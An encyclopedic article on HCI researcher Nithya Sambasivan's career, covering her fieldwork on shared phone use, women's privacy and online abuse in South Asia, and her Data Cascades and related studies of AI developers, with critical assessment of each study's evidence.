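# Nithya Sambasivan: career and research in human-computer interaction

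## Education, posts and awards

Nithya Sambasivan is a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how to design systems that suit them. She worked at Google from about 2012 until late 2021 or early 2022. Most of her research concerns people in the Global South, her papers' term for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Her two best-known papers are from 2021. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, usually called Data Cascades, describes how neglecting data early in an AI project leads to harm later. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, she and her co-authors argue that Western methods for judging whether automated decisions treat groups fairly do not carry over to India.

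Accounts of Sambasivan's career repeatedly mention CHI, ICTD and PAIR. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) runs CHI, the main yearly HCI conference. CHI's Best Paper award goes to the top one per cent of submissions, according to the CV of Shivani Kapania, who worked under Sambasivan at Google; an Honourable Mention is the level below. ICTD (information and communication technologies and development) is both a field of research on technology in low-income settings and that field's conference. PAIR (People + AI Research) is a Google team that studies how people build and use AI. It does basic research and also makes tools and design frameworks, according to *What drives Nithya Sambasivan’s fight for fairness*, an undated Google profile.

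### Education

According to the CV in her doctoral thesis, *Production of Use* (Sambasivan, 2012), Sambasivan earned a bachelor's in electronics and communication engineering from Anna University in 2005, a master's in HCI from the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2007, and a second master's (2009) and a PhD (2012) from the University of California, Irvine.

In Reeve's *Working for gender equity online*, an undated interview on a Google site, Sambasivan traced her later direction to a Georgia Tech project on kiosks for rural communities in south India. Until then she had seen technology as general infrastructure, built without regard for the people who used it. From the kiosks she learned that a designer can build for one community and its needs. Her early publications were still varied, with papers on brain-computer interfaces, large touch screens and a navigation app for pedestrians.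 In April 2007, the year of her master's, she also helped to organise a CHI workshop on user-centred design and international development, and she continued to work in that area.

The university's record of her thesis, *Production of Use: Reconceptualizing "the User" in Low-income Communities in Urban India*, lists the anthropologist Bonnie Nardi as her adviser and Alladi Venkatesh and Edward Cutrell as the other committee members. Her degree was in "Information and Computer Sciences", according to the thesis's title page, though some later biographies give "Informatics" or "Information and Computer Science", and her Google profile gives HCI.

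In her thesis, Sambasivan attacked a basic idea in HCI, where researchers tend to picture "the user" as one person who owns a device, sits in front of it and knows how to work it. She compared three groups in Indian cities (domestic workers in slums, sex workers, and very small businesses) and found that use was often shared. She proposed "production of use" as a better unit of analysis because it allows for several people involved in using a single device and includes their social and economic setting.

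She reached these communities through Microsoft Research India, where she interned year after year with Cutrell as her mentor. The lab and a Google Anita Borg scholarship both helped pay for her thesis, so Google had funded her work before it hired her. By the time she graduated, her CV listed five CHI papers, four of them with her as first author.

### Google

Sambasivan probably joined Google in 2012 or soon after. She told Reeve that she had been there for "more than six years", in an interview that cites a paper from August 2018. The date also fits her account that the offer came as she was finishing her doctorate and considering what to do next. Her job was user research for products in internet access, electrification and civic engagement.

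Sambasivan published little between 2013 and 2016. A bibliographic index of computer scientists lists under her name a 2013 paper on a trial of mobile data pricing in Ghana, then nothing until 2016, when studies of broadband and public Wi-Fi begin to appear. Product work may explain the gap, since much of it is never presented at conferences.

At the time of the interview she was a senior user experience researcher working on AI and Next Billion Users, Google's name for people newly coming online, mostly in emerging markets, and for its work on products for them. She described her job as having two halves. In the first, she chose a problem based on what product teams wanted to know and her own reading of economic and technical trends, then studied it, mostly with qualitative or mixed methods. In the second, she took the results back to the product teams and tried to get the findings into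 their plans and designs. She was also already studying how people in emerging markets used and perceived AI, which soon became her main subject.

In its profile of her, Google credits her research with contributing to several product features, including Safe Folder in the Files Go app, the incognito mode of Google Go and the privacy design of Neighbourly. The profile does not link specific findings to features, so it is hard to judge how much she contributed to any of them.

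She later founded the HCI group at Google Research India, the company's laboratory in Bangalore. Google Research India advertised a new "HCI-AI group" on an academic mailing list, with Sambasivan as the contact. The notice's text is undated, but it links to a Google post of November 2018. Kapania started at Google Research in Bangalore in May 2020 with Sambasivan among her advisers, so the group most likely began between those dates.

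The notice is the best evidence of the kind of group she wanted. It advertised full-time research posts combining HCI and machine learning, in natural language processing, intelligent user interfaces, technology and global development, and data visualisation. Candidates needed a PhD in HCI or a related field, a strong record at the leading HCI conferences, evidence of real-world impact, and some understanding or experience of AI. Besides the permanent posts, there were one- to two-year places for postdoctoral researchers and exceptional graduates without a doctorate, visits by university faculty, and student projects. Applicants from under-represented Indian communities were especially welcome.

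The announcement of Sambasivan's talk on 1 February 2021, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, lists her as Staff Researcher at PAIR and leader of the HCI-AI group in Bangalore. She was promoted to the staff-level title between the interview with Reeve and this talk, but the date is not public.

The biography for Sambasivan's 2022 talk at the University of Chicago, *All Equation, No Human*, credits her with having "set up the Accra HCI team" and with founding and managing the one in Bangalore. It does not say she managed the Ghanaian team, and it gives no year, size or names for it. It adds that both cities had few existing routes into HCI.

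The same biography, from a talk on 19 April 2022, describes Sambasivan as a "former Staff Research Scientist at Google Research". A notice for a University of Washington talk on 27 October 2021 still had her leading the HCI group at Google Research India. She therefore left between the two talks, or possibly a little before the first, since speakers often send in their biographies weeks ahead. Neither source gives a reason for her departure.

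Sambasivan spoke on the same subject after changing employers, and the abstracts of the two talks are almost word for word the same. In both, she discusses how AI developers treat data, expertise and fairness, and argues that the field prizes the model at the expense of all three.

### After Google

The April 2022 notice describes Sambasivan as a "sociotechnical researcher" and names no employer. Her next recorded affiliation is "Independent Researcher" in California, in *AI for Accessibility* (Kameswaran, Robinson and colleagues, September 2023), a short position paper on which she is third author. No public document shows a later post. The last paper under her name in the bibliographic index is from 2024.

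That paper is Kameswaran, Robinson and colleagues' *Help and The Social Construction of Access* (2024), which appeared at ASSETS, the ACM conference on computers and accessibility. Google's page for it gives no affiliations and omits Meredith Ringel Morris, the fifth author according to first author Vaishnav Kameswaran's CV.

The paper challenges a common aim of assistive technology, to let people with disabilities do things alone. Some researchers instead emphasize "interdependence", meaning that people rely on one another and that access often depends on it. The evidence for that view had come from rich countries. Kameswaran and colleagues looked for evidence in India by studying how people with visual impairments find their way around indoors. They interviewed people with visual impairments and their companions, and ran a video-diary study. They found that help from others was central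 to overcoming both physical and social barriers, and that it took work to arrange and carry out. They sorted this help into three kinds: self-initiated, serendipitous and obligatory.

The 2023 position paper appears to draw on the same fieldwork and gives more detail. Kameswaran and colleagues interviewed eleven people with visual impairments. Six of them then sent in short clips, filmed by a friend or relative, of themselves moving through buildings. Existing indoor navigation systems tend to be designed for wide corridors and thin crowds, or for buildings whose owners can install Bluetooth beacons. The buildings in this study were cramped and crowded, and had no accessibility support. Most participants had a smartphone but little access to a computer.

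The participants also asked for something different. They wanted AI to help them find a human guide. Women wanted a female guide, and if the guide was a man, they wanted technology that would spare them physical contact, because a guide normally holds the other person by the elbow and onlookers may mistake this for intimacy. Although participants wanted help, they also wanted others to see them as competent rather than dependent.

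Eleven interviews can show that such preferences exist, but not how common they are. The filming may also have skewed the evidence somewhat, since by design everyone in the clips had a companion. Help can also be categorized differently. In his own doctoral thesis, *Help Facilitates Accessibility*, Kameswaran (2024) used the same combination of interviews and video diaries but identified two kinds of help rather than three, "dutiful" and "compassionate". He also discussed how help goes wrong, such as when it is incorrect or unwanted.

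The study behind the 2024 paper very probably began at Google, so the paper shouldn't be read as evidence of a new research programme after Sambasivan left. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, Kameswaran thanks Sambasivan, Gaurav Aggarwal and Jerry Robinson, all co-authors of the paper, as people he worked with or learned from around "a brief stint in 2021" at the company. The paper does fit her older interests closely, since in her own thesis she had also objected to picturing the user as a person alone with a device.

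### Paper awards

Four of her papers appear with an award in an author's CV or publication list. Her thesis CV lists the two early ones, the publication list *Reaching out for Next Billion Users with Google* lists the one from 2019, and Kapania's CV lists the one from 2021.

| Paper | Venue | Year | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediated Technology Use in Developing Communities | CHI | 2010 | Honourable Mention |
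| Designing a Phone Broadcasting System for Urban Sex Workers in India | CHI | 2011 | Honourable Mention |
| "They Don't Leave Us Alone Anywhere We Go" (on gender and digital abuse in South Asia) | CHI | 2019 | Best Paper |
| "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work" (Data Cascades) | CHI | 2021 | Best Paper |

The list may be incomplete. The biography for Sambasivan's October 2021 talk includes "numerous best paper awards and nominations at CHI, SOUPS, and ICTD" but does not name the papers. The only candidate from SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security, is a 2018 study of how women in South Asia keep their phones private, because the *Nithya Sambasivan* index has no other paper of hers there. It is unclear whether that study won an award or was only nominated. She had several papers at ICTD before 2021, so the ICTD claim could refer to any of them.

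None of these lists shows an award for her CHI 2018 paper, on why women enter and leave computing in India, or for her four papers at CHI 2022. Google's *CHI 2022* (2022), the company's programme for the conference, marks a paper by other Google researchers as an Honourable Mention but none of hers.

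## Fieldwork, trials and surveys with technology users

### Intermediated use

Sambasivan wrote *Intermediated technology use in developing communities* (2010) with Edward Cutrell, Kentaro Toyama and Bonnie Nardi after ethnographic fieldwork (long observation and interviews in people's own surroundings) in two Bangalore slums. The paper describes "intermediated use", in which someone with the skill operates a phone or computer for a person who cannot read, does not know how to work the device or cannot afford one. It distinguishes three forms. In "proximate enabling" the helper enters what the other person wants into the device, in "proximate translation" the helper explains what comes out of it, and in "surrogate usage" the helper does both. Pictures in Sambasivan's thesis show everyday examples of such help: a neighbour sets up the camera on Saroja's phone, Sangeetha's children read aloud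 from a newspaper, and Sharanya reads printouts to other women.

Most devices are designed for one user. A log-in identifies one person, usage counts equate each phone with one user, and a usability test checks whether the person at the screen can finish the task. These assumptions all fail in a slum household, where one person operates the phone for another and sees whatever passes through it. Sambasivan told Reeve that people in the slums had much more access to phones than one would infer from ownership figures. In her thesis, she therefore treated use, authority and ownership as separate matters for a designer.

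HCI researchers had already noticed intermediaries, mainly the operators of village computer kiosks. A pilot experiment, *Intermediated technology interaction in rural contexts* (2009), tested whether making the operator more or less prominent than the machine changed people's attitudes to the information. Sambasivan and her co-authors looked instead at help inside a community, and sorted it by what the helper does. Such fieldwork can show how this help works and why people need it, but not how common each form is, even in Bangalore.

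### The phone broadcasting system

Sambasivan's next Bangalore study was of sex workers who guarded their phones closely. Pragati, a healthcare project for sex workers, relied on field workers to spread news by word of mouth, which could take days. Members forgot the dates of HIV tests and loan repayments, and those who repaid late could not take out new loans for two months. Sambasivan, Weber and Cutrell spent three months at one of Pragati's drop-in shelters, interviewed 21 sex workers, and then built an automated calling system, described in *Designing a Phone Broadcasting System for Urban Sex Workers in India* (2011).

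Phones were an obvious channel, since Pragati's administrators said 97 per cent of members owned one, when India as a whole had about 55 mobile subscriptions per 100 people. But many of the women had told their families that they sewed garments or did domestic work, and they used two phones, or one phone with two SIM cards, to keep up the story. Lakshmi, a 45-year-old mother of three, switched off her work phone and hid it in her purse when she was at home. She freely shared her other phone, which the household used as a landline and radio, so poverty alone does not explain who shares a device.

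A badly timed or badly worded call could expose a woman to her family, and most of the design follows from that risk:

- The team kept all the software on a server, so that no application on the handset could incriminate its owner.
- They used speech, since text messages would have excluded women who could not read.
- Geetha, a well-liked Pragati field coordinator, recorded the messages, because members already trusted her.
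- The recordings left out names, sex work and HIV. The one about testing advertised "healthcare camps" in the style of a radio advertisement.
- Messages were short, from about 13 to 31 seconds, to interrupt as little as possible.
- The system rang in the late afternoon or early evening, when women who worked by day were out and those who worked by night were resting or getting ready.

Between July and September 2010 the team tried the system on four kinds of message.

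| Message | Calls made | Answered | Heard to the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a new shelter | 35 | 29 | 27 | 10 women came; 5 of them had not heard from field workers |
| Loan reminder | 23 | 22 | 20 | No difference in on-time payment |
| Medical testing | 230 | 207 | 121 | No attendance figure |
| Computer training (two rounds) | 627 | 441 | 354 | 63 of the 330 women on the list came |

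These figures mainly measure reach, which was good but erratic. Calls about the computer training went out at the same time of day on the Friday and the Monday, but 41 per cent got through on the Friday and 97 per cent on the Monday. The training is also the best evidence that a call could change what people did, because Pragati's field workers did not announce the training themselves. Five more women came after hearing about it some other way.

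The results of the loan reminders are harder to interpret. Between 77 and 78 per cent of borrowers paid on time, whether or not they had received a call. Sambasivan and colleagues pointed out that three of the women called had paid very late because of illness or a death in the family. Without those three, the women called paid 1.59 days early on average, compared with 0.88 days for those not called. This is weak evidence that the calls worked, because the adjustment removed late payers from only one group. The team also did not assign borrowers at random. Those not called were the borrowers whose numbers Pragati did not have. Some of them heard about the deadline from friends who had been called, which would hide part of any effect. The women interviewed all said the reminders helped, but Sambasivan and colleagues acknowledged that a borrower also needs to have the money.

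The interviews were more informative about trust. The team had considered using a film star's voice, but learned that members would have found it suspicious for messages about health and money. Several women mistook the recording for a live call, and some rang Pragati's office or their field worker afterwards. The study is also evidence against treating a phone number as a person's identity, as mobile banking does, because these women kept several numbers, changed them often and lost phones. In the Centre for Internet and Society's *For sex workers, mobile phone becomes a double-edged sword*, a 2019 press report, the activist Uma Umesh described some other sex workers who also used a separate work SIM with clients.

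### Connectivity studies

At Google, Sambasivan studied what people pay for internet access and what they must do to get it. The index *Nithya Sambasivan* lists the 2013 trial in Ghana, which concerned price transparency (letting people see what their browsing costs), and *Imagined Connectivities*, a 2017 CHI paper on public Wi-Fi in urban India that she wrote with Paul Aoki. One finding from the Wi-Fi research led towards her later work. Women in Indian cities feared impersonation when they had to give a phone number to log in, as Sambasivan, Batool and colleagues (2019) recall in *They Don’t Leave Us Alone Anywhere We Go*. The log-in page could therefore put women off even a cheap, nearby network, but the reported fear does not show how many stayed away because of it.

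### Women's access and privacy

Her largest project at Google was about women online. Sambasivan told Reeve that her team and its university partners interviewed 363 people in Brazil, Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan, then surveyed 3,500. The women ranged from farm workers to doctoral students. The team also asked male partners, brothers, fathers and friends for their views on women's access to technology.

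She grouped the results under access, content and community, privacy, and safety. Access meant whether a woman could go online on her own terms. Housework left many women little free time, and using the internet could damage their reputations, since people associated it with strangers and promiscuity. Women had trouble finding the local material they wanted on money, education, skills, health and relationships. They also limited their posts and comments because they expected harassment or judgement.

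A survey of 3,500 people could show how widespread these problems were if the sample was sound. In the interview, Sambasivan gave no survey percentages and did not explain how the team chose respondents, so it is unclear how much of her account is based on the survey.

The two main papers on privacy and abuse cover three countries, India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, rather than seven. The abuse paper uses interviews and focus groups with 199 women and six staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The privacy paper, *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018), is a qualitative study. Eight of its nine authors also wrote the abuse paper, which thanks the ninth, so both papers very probably come from the same fieldwork rather than from two independent studies.

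The privacy paper won the IAPP SOUPS Privacy Award. It starts from families' expectation that women in these countries will share their phones and let relatives see what they do on them. About half of the participants found this monitoring acceptable as protection against viruses or unwanted attention, while the other half felt coerced. Refusing to hand over a phone, especially to someone with more authority, could seem rude, so women looked for ways to keep things private while appearing to do what their families expected. Sambasivan and colleagues called these practices "performative".

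Each method had a drawback. About 58 per cent of the women regularly locked their phones with a PIN or pattern, which helped against strangers and thieves but rarely against close family. An app lock protects a single application or folder, so a woman could lend her phone and still hide her messages. But people sitting nearby could watch her type the password, and the lock prompted relatives to ask what she was hiding. Deleting a chat or a search left no such clue, but she lost the content. Private browsing modes hid more, but participants had trouble finding them. Many women avoided certain apps, which limited what they could do with their phones.

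All the participants had some way of keeping things private, including those who, as in the paper's title, thought of "privacy" as a concern for other people. A survey that asked these women whether they cared about privacy could easily produce the wrong answer, which makes long interviews worth the effort.

Other researchers have worked on the same problem. *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff* (Ahmed, Haque and colleagues, 2019) explored a "tiered" design for shared phones in Bangladesh, built around an account that the owner can open to others. *(Virtuous) Wives Don't Have Anything to Hide* (Chakraborty and Garg, 2025), an ethnographic study, found that married women in rural India still had to balance privacy against norms about hiding things.

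### Digital abuse

For the abuse paper, the team held 58 focus groups of three women each and 25 individual interviews between May 2017 and January 2018, with 103 participants in India, 52 in Pakistan and 44 in Bangladesh. The researchers sought ordinary technology users rather than victims of abuse, but 72 per cent of participants described having been abused themselves.

Sambasivan and colleagues sorted online abuse into three types. Cyberstalking, which 66 per cent of participants reported, meant persistent unwanted contact from strangers, mostly friend requests, calls and messages. One woman had advertised a scooter on a classifieds app and received requests for sex. Impersonation (15 per cent) included false profiles and pornographic images with the victim's face added. Leaks of personal content (14 per cent) were the most damaging, partly because the content could be so innocuous. An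 NGO worker in Pakistan said that in conservative areas even a fully clothed photograph could lead to suicide. Men used such photographs, or screenshots of a casual chat, to blackmail women, and 5 per cent of participants had been coerced into a relationship. Eight women reported physical violence as a result of online abuse, sometimes from brothers or uncles who had found out.

Very few of the women used official channels. Family or friends helped 47 per cent, while 7 per cent turned to NGOs, 2 per cent to the platform and 1 per cent to the police, always with an NGO's help. They had practical reasons for avoiding official channels. A woman blackmailed over a nude photograph had to give the police a printout, which any officer might then see. In Peshawar, male students demanded phone credit in return for not leaking women's photographs and numbers. The abuse continued during the week of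 exchanges between the platform and an NGO that it took to get the page translated from Pashto. To protect themselves, 41 per cent of participants used a profile picture that didn't show their face, such as a flower or a baby, and 59 per cent limited what they shared.

Sambasivan and colleagues warn that the percentages describe their sample and are not rates for South Asian women. They recruited participants through agencies, NGOs and personal contacts, and told them the subject in advance, which may have attracted women with abuse to report. Shame, and the presence of acquaintances in the focus groups, could have led participants to report less. All 11 LGBTQ+ participants and both participants with disabilities reported abuse, but those groups are too small to estimate a rate.

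In places the paper draws stronger conclusions than its own warning allows. It treats the gap between its 14 per cent for leaks and the 2 per cent in an American survey as a difference in prevalence. There may be such a difference, but these two figures cannot establish it. The American figure covers only revenge porn, the sharing of sexual images without consent, while the South Asian figure covers any personal content, including ordinary chats and names, and comes from conversations that lasted about two hours.

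The paper's explanation of why women do not report abuse has better support. USAID's *Technology-Facilitated GBV*, a review of gender-based violence in the Asia-Pacific region, draws on other studies and lists similar barriers: people did not know how to report, or thought the platform would do nothing. This abuse is hard for platforms to police because a clothed photograph breaks no rule, and automatic systems may miss an attack that stays within one neighbourhood. Sambasivan's paper also argues that if abuse keeps women offline, datasets will contain too few of them, a point she later developed in her research on AI.

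### Women in Indian computing

In *The Unexpected Entry and Exodus of Women in Computing and HCI* (2018), Divy Thakkar, Sambasivan, Purva Yardi, Pratap Sudarshan and Toyama examined women's participation in the two fields in India. Women made up 45 per cent of computer science students in Indian universities, against 18 per cent in the United States, but only an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of India's HCI community, about half the American share. Thakkar and colleagues did qualitative research with Indian researchers and professionals, from undergraduates to senior scientists, and concluded that cultural norms had a strong influence.

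Sambasivan told Reeve that the same family expectations help women enter computing and later push them out. A first degree in computing promises a stable income, a safe office and better marriage prospects, especially compared with civil or mechanical engineering. A higher degree can make a woman seem "over-educated" when her family looks for a husband. Childcare and housework then fall mostly on her, few employers offer paternity leave, and women who take a break find it hard to return. Many also lacked role models from similar backgrounds who might have persuaded them and their parents.

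Interviewing women at different career stages is a good way to study their motives, but the study did not follow the same women over time. It recruited researchers and professionals, so it may have missed some women who had left computing. The drop from 45 per cent to 25 or 30 per cent compares students in one field with members of a smaller, specialised field, so it does not measure how many women leave.

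### Influence on Google products

The clearest product of this research is a set of videos. Sambasivan told Reeve that her team acted on the finding about role models by interviewing nine Indian scientists about their careers. Google lists the "Women in STEM videos" among the results of her work.

The link is less direct for software. The privacy paper recommended tools for hiding content and private modes that are easier to find. Two of the features that Google credits partly to her research fit those recommendations: Safe Folder, which keeps files behind a PIN, and Google Go's incognito mode. But the credit comes from her own employer, and the fit is weak evidence of influence because private browsing and locked folders are common features that product teams could have chosen for other reasons.

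Google's profile includes no test of whether the features help the women she interviewed. Safe Folder could easily have the same problem the women described with app locks, because a relative who sees a PIN request may ask what is behind it.

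## Interviews with AI developers about data and expertise

### The Data Cascades study

For Data Cascades, her prize-winning 2021 CHI paper, Sambasivan and five Google colleagues (Shivani Kapania, Hannah Highfill, Diana Akrong, Praveen Paritosh and Lora Aroyo) interviewed 53 AI practitioners between May and July 2020. The practitioners worked on "high-stakes" AI, meaning AI used where errors can seriously harm living beings.

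Twenty-three of the practitioners worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries, mostly Nigeria. Health was the most common field, with 19 people, followed by food and farming, with 10. Others worked on loans, landslides, road safety or poaching. More than half worked at startups, and 45 of the 53 were men.

The team found participants through developer communities, mailing lists, professional networks and personal contacts, then through those participants' own contacts. They chose interviewees for their relevance to the subject and stopped when further interviews added little. Each interview lasted about 75 minutes and covered a project's data from collection to live use, including who was accountable for it and what rewards there were for looking after it. The researchers could not watch developers at work because of the pandemic,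 so the findings rest on developers' accounts of their own projects.

Two researchers read the transcripts independently and drew up categories, which the team then refined in discussion. The team settled on three broad categories (the features, contributing factors and types of data cascades) and 18 narrower ones. They did not measure how closely the two readers agreed, because they considered the categories a step in the research rather than its result. Many qualitative researchers take that view, but it fits poorly with the paper's use of percentages reported to one decimal place.

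Sambasivan and her co-authors define data cascades as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". These cascades leave a project with technical debt, meaning shortcuts and defects that someone will have to fix later. A cascade usually begins while a team is defining or collecting its data and becomes apparent after the team has built the model, often once it is in live use. Developers rarely anticipate cascades because their usual metrics, such as accuracy, measure the whole system and give little information about the data.

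One of the cases comes from wildlife conservation in India, where a team built a model to predict where poachers would strike. The records used to train it left out most of the poaching attacks, and the developers, who were not wildlife experts, did not notice. The standard check is to test a model on data held back from training, but the held-back data has the same gaps, so a model can pass easily and still be wrong about where poaching happens.

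The team then put the model into use. Patrollers disputed the predicted locations, and the developers learned how much was missing only by working through the problem with them. The patrols were already stretched, and if they had concentrated on the wrong places, poachers could have moved elsewhere. The developer described this as a risk, and the paper does not report that it happened.

### Causes of data cascades

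Sambasivan and her co-authors sorted the cascades into four types by cause. The table gives the share of practitioners who reported each type, and a person could report more than one.

| Cause | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with an unstable physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little expertise in the field of application | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
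| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

The most common problem came from training models on clean data and then using them in noisy, changing conditions. Specks of dust on images caused models for detecting eye disease to fail. Bad weather could shift a roadside camera slightly and stop a system from recognising traffic violations. These cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared once the system was in live use.

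The poaching case is an example of missing expertise, as is a problem that a developer in credit assessment described. The model learned from an insurer's past decisions on claims, but the developer estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of those decisions were wrong, and nobody could correct them.

Nurses, patrollers and farmers faced conflicting rewards when they had to collect data on top of their own jobs, often without adequate pay. A startup founder in India said a community health worker had lost interest in the task because the salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month however good the data was. An American robotics team lost four months of medical data to poor documentation after collaborators changed the data's format without understanding the context. An aquaculture team kept such thorough field notes that a recorded lunch break time later saved a large part of a dataset.

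Eight of the 14 practitioners in Africa reported conflicting rewards, compared with two of the 16 in the United States. A plausible reason is that the US practitioners mostly started from existing sources such as satellite images, while most of the others had to create datasets from scratch with partners in the field. But the groups are so small that a few different interviewees could have changed these proportions a great deal.

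The paper attributes much of this to what the profession rewards. Its title, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", quotes a healthcare developer in India. New models bring publications, citations and jobs, while careful data work is slow and hard to show to a manager or client. Universities add to the problem by teaching with tidy practice datasets, so graduates first encounter messy data at work.

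### What the percentages measure

Of the 53 practitioners, 49 (92 per cent) had experienced at least one data cascade, and 24 (45.3 per cent) reported at least two. The paper words the second figure in two ways. In the introduction, these practitioners reported two or more cascades "in a given project". In the findings, they experienced two or more "each", which could include cascades from different projects. The second reading fits the method better, since the researchers coded each transcript for that individual's experiences.

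Neither number is a failure rate for AI projects. A developer who had a cascade in one of ten projects counts the same towards the 92 per cent as a developer who had cascades in all ten. The paper doesn't report how many projects the developers had worked on or how many went wrong, so readers can't calculate a rate. Cascades also didn't always make a project fail. Their effects ranged from wasted time to abandoned projects and harm to the people a system was meant to help.

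Sambasivan and her co-authors also recruited partly through personal contacts and asked directly about data problems. This is a good way to collect examples, but it does not reliably show how common the problems are, so the abstract's phrase "92% prevalence" is misleading. They interviewed nobody from ordinary commercial AI for comparison, so the study cannot show that high-stakes projects suffer more. The interviews are much better evidence of how a small data fault turns into a large problem, since a few detailed cases are enough to show that.

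### Proposed remedies

The paper's central proposal is "data excellence", by which its authors mean treating care for data as valuable work in its own right. They make several practical suggestions:

- Researchers should develop measures of how faithfully and completely a dataset represents its subject, so that developers can catch faults before they train a model.
- Conferences should make research on data mainstream and require authors to document their datasets. Employers should count the collection, documentation and repair of data towards promotion.
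- Field experts should take part throughout a project and share in the rewards, for example as co-authors.
- Universities should teach students to collect, curate and document data, and to work with people from other disciplines.
- Teams need better tools for defining a dataset at the start and for monitoring live data after launch.
- Open datasets, collection tools and training would help developers in Africa and India, who have much the same access to models as Americans but far less data.

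The interviews support some of this. The teams with the fewest cascades ran their models often, kept clear records, monitored incoming data and worked closely with field experts. One developer reported that collectors became more careful once they could see the quality of their data in real time. These are developers' own accounts, and well-funded teams may find it easier to do all of these things. Money alone also does not reliably solve data problems. In a few projects, high payments led collectors to gather too much of one kind of data, which skewed the dataset.

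The research contributed to the PAIR Guidebook, Google's guide for AI developers and designers. Sambasivan (2021) writes in *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, a post on Google's research blog, that the study led to new guidelines in the guidebook on collecting and evaluating data.

### The NeurIPS track and the standing of data work

The biography for Sambasivan's April 2022 talk credits her work with "motivating the NeurIPS Datasets track". NeurIPS is one of the main machine learning conferences. The track opened in 2021 and gives papers on datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) their own reviewing rules.

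*Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, by Joaquin Vanschoren and Yeung, cites Data Cascades in its first sentence for the point that good models need good data. In his 2025 slides, *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, Vanschoren describes data in 2021 as the most "under-valued and de-glamorised" aspect of AI, the same wording as in the Data Cascades abstract.

The organisers also had other reasons for opening the track. Fewer than five accepted papers a year at NeurIPS had focused on new datasets, and the usual reviewing rules suited such papers badly because reviewers often cannot assess a dataset without learning who made it. The announcement also cites other critics of machine learning data, and Sambasivan is not among the five people thanked in it for comments. Her paper was one of the motivations for the track, but these documents do not show whether the track would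 have opened without it.

Vanschoren and Yeung reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* that the track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174. Not all of these introduced datasets, because the track also takes benchmarks, audits and studies of existing data. By 2025 the organisers required authors to host their datasets and describe them in Croissant, a common machine-readable format that about 700,000 datasets now use.

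Maintenance is still a problem. According to Vanschoren, many datasets and benchmarks are no longer accessible. Authors complain that detailed descriptions take too much work, while reviewers complain that they get too little detail. This is roughly what one would expect if researchers get credit for publishing datasets but very little for maintaining them.

Less seems to have changed elsewhere. In *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026), an interview published by the research lab Answer.AI, the interviewee named Data Cascades when asked which incentives in AI worried her most. She also thought that method still received less attention than model design. This is one person's judgement, but there is related evidence from research on annotation, the labelling of data for a model to learn from. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies from 2020 to 2025 at seven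 leading venues and criticised the treatment of disagreement between annotators as noise, when it may reflect real differences in how people see the material. The review is not fully independent of Sambasivan's work, since Kapania and Ding Wang, who also co-wrote it, had been her co-authors at Google.

This evidence suggests that data work has become more respected as a subject for publication. The 2021 complaint was also about the people who enter the data, such as nurses and patrollers, and a conference track does little to help them.

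### Field experts and annotators

Sambasivan's next study of developers, *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022), drew on 68 interviews with developers building AI for low-resource settings. It looked directly at how these developers dealt with domain experts, people such as farmers and radiologists who know the subject a model is about.

The developers mostly treated the experts as data collectors and gave them standard, repeatable tasks. Some regarded the expert as a dataset in human form. When the data turned out badly, they blamed the experts' working habits and described them as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant. They responded by trying to discipline the experts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in Normal Tech's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), quote a line from the study that mentions two methods, surveillance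 and gamification (adding game-like rewards to the work).

Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan infer that AI development in poor areas "deskills" local experts because it uses people with trained judgement for data entry. They want developers to treat the experts as technical partners who help create both the dataset and the model, and to account for the extra labour involved.

The interviews are strong evidence of developers' attitudes, since few people would invent such unflattering views of their own partners. They are weaker evidence about the experts, because developers cannot reliably report whether a radiologist was careless or whether the work eroded anyone's skills. The Data Cascades interviews suggest that poor incentives are another explanation for bad data. Some field workers made up entries when they were unpaid or paid per task. The same interviews include a few counterexamples to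 deskilling, in which collectors learned a speciality on an AI project, such as identifying seeds, and then started businesses in it.

Later work suggests that respect for experts does not solve the problem by itself. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) is an ethnographic study of a team that worked with teaching experts to develop a system based on a large language model. The developers valued the experts' advice and the experts wanted to help, but they ran short of resources, and the experts found that short written answers could not convey their reasoning about how to teach. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of machine learning papers, identifies an even more basic problem, which is that researchers often do not specify what makes their "experts" expert.

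Annotators have even lower status. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for self-driving vehicles, along with 10 managers in the industry and 12 engineers who used such data. The annotators had salaried jobs, often had engineering degrees, and hoped to move into AI development. But their contracts lasted only 12 to 18 months on average, and few advanced. Companies commonly raised the daily target as soon as workers could meet it.

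### Model centrism

Sambasivan combined these findings in her 2021 and 2022 talks on model centrism, her term for treating a model's performance as the measure of success. In *The Myopia of Model Centrism* (2022), a recorded lecture in Georgia Tech's archive, she argues that developers neglect data, expertise and fairness, although these largely determine how a model turns out. She says this produces brittle technology that displaces complex arrangements that already worked.

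Her interview studies support the points about data and expertise well. The claim that AI displaces working systems has much less support. Testing it would require comparing a clinic or a wildlife reserve before and after the technology arrived, which interviews with developers cannot do.

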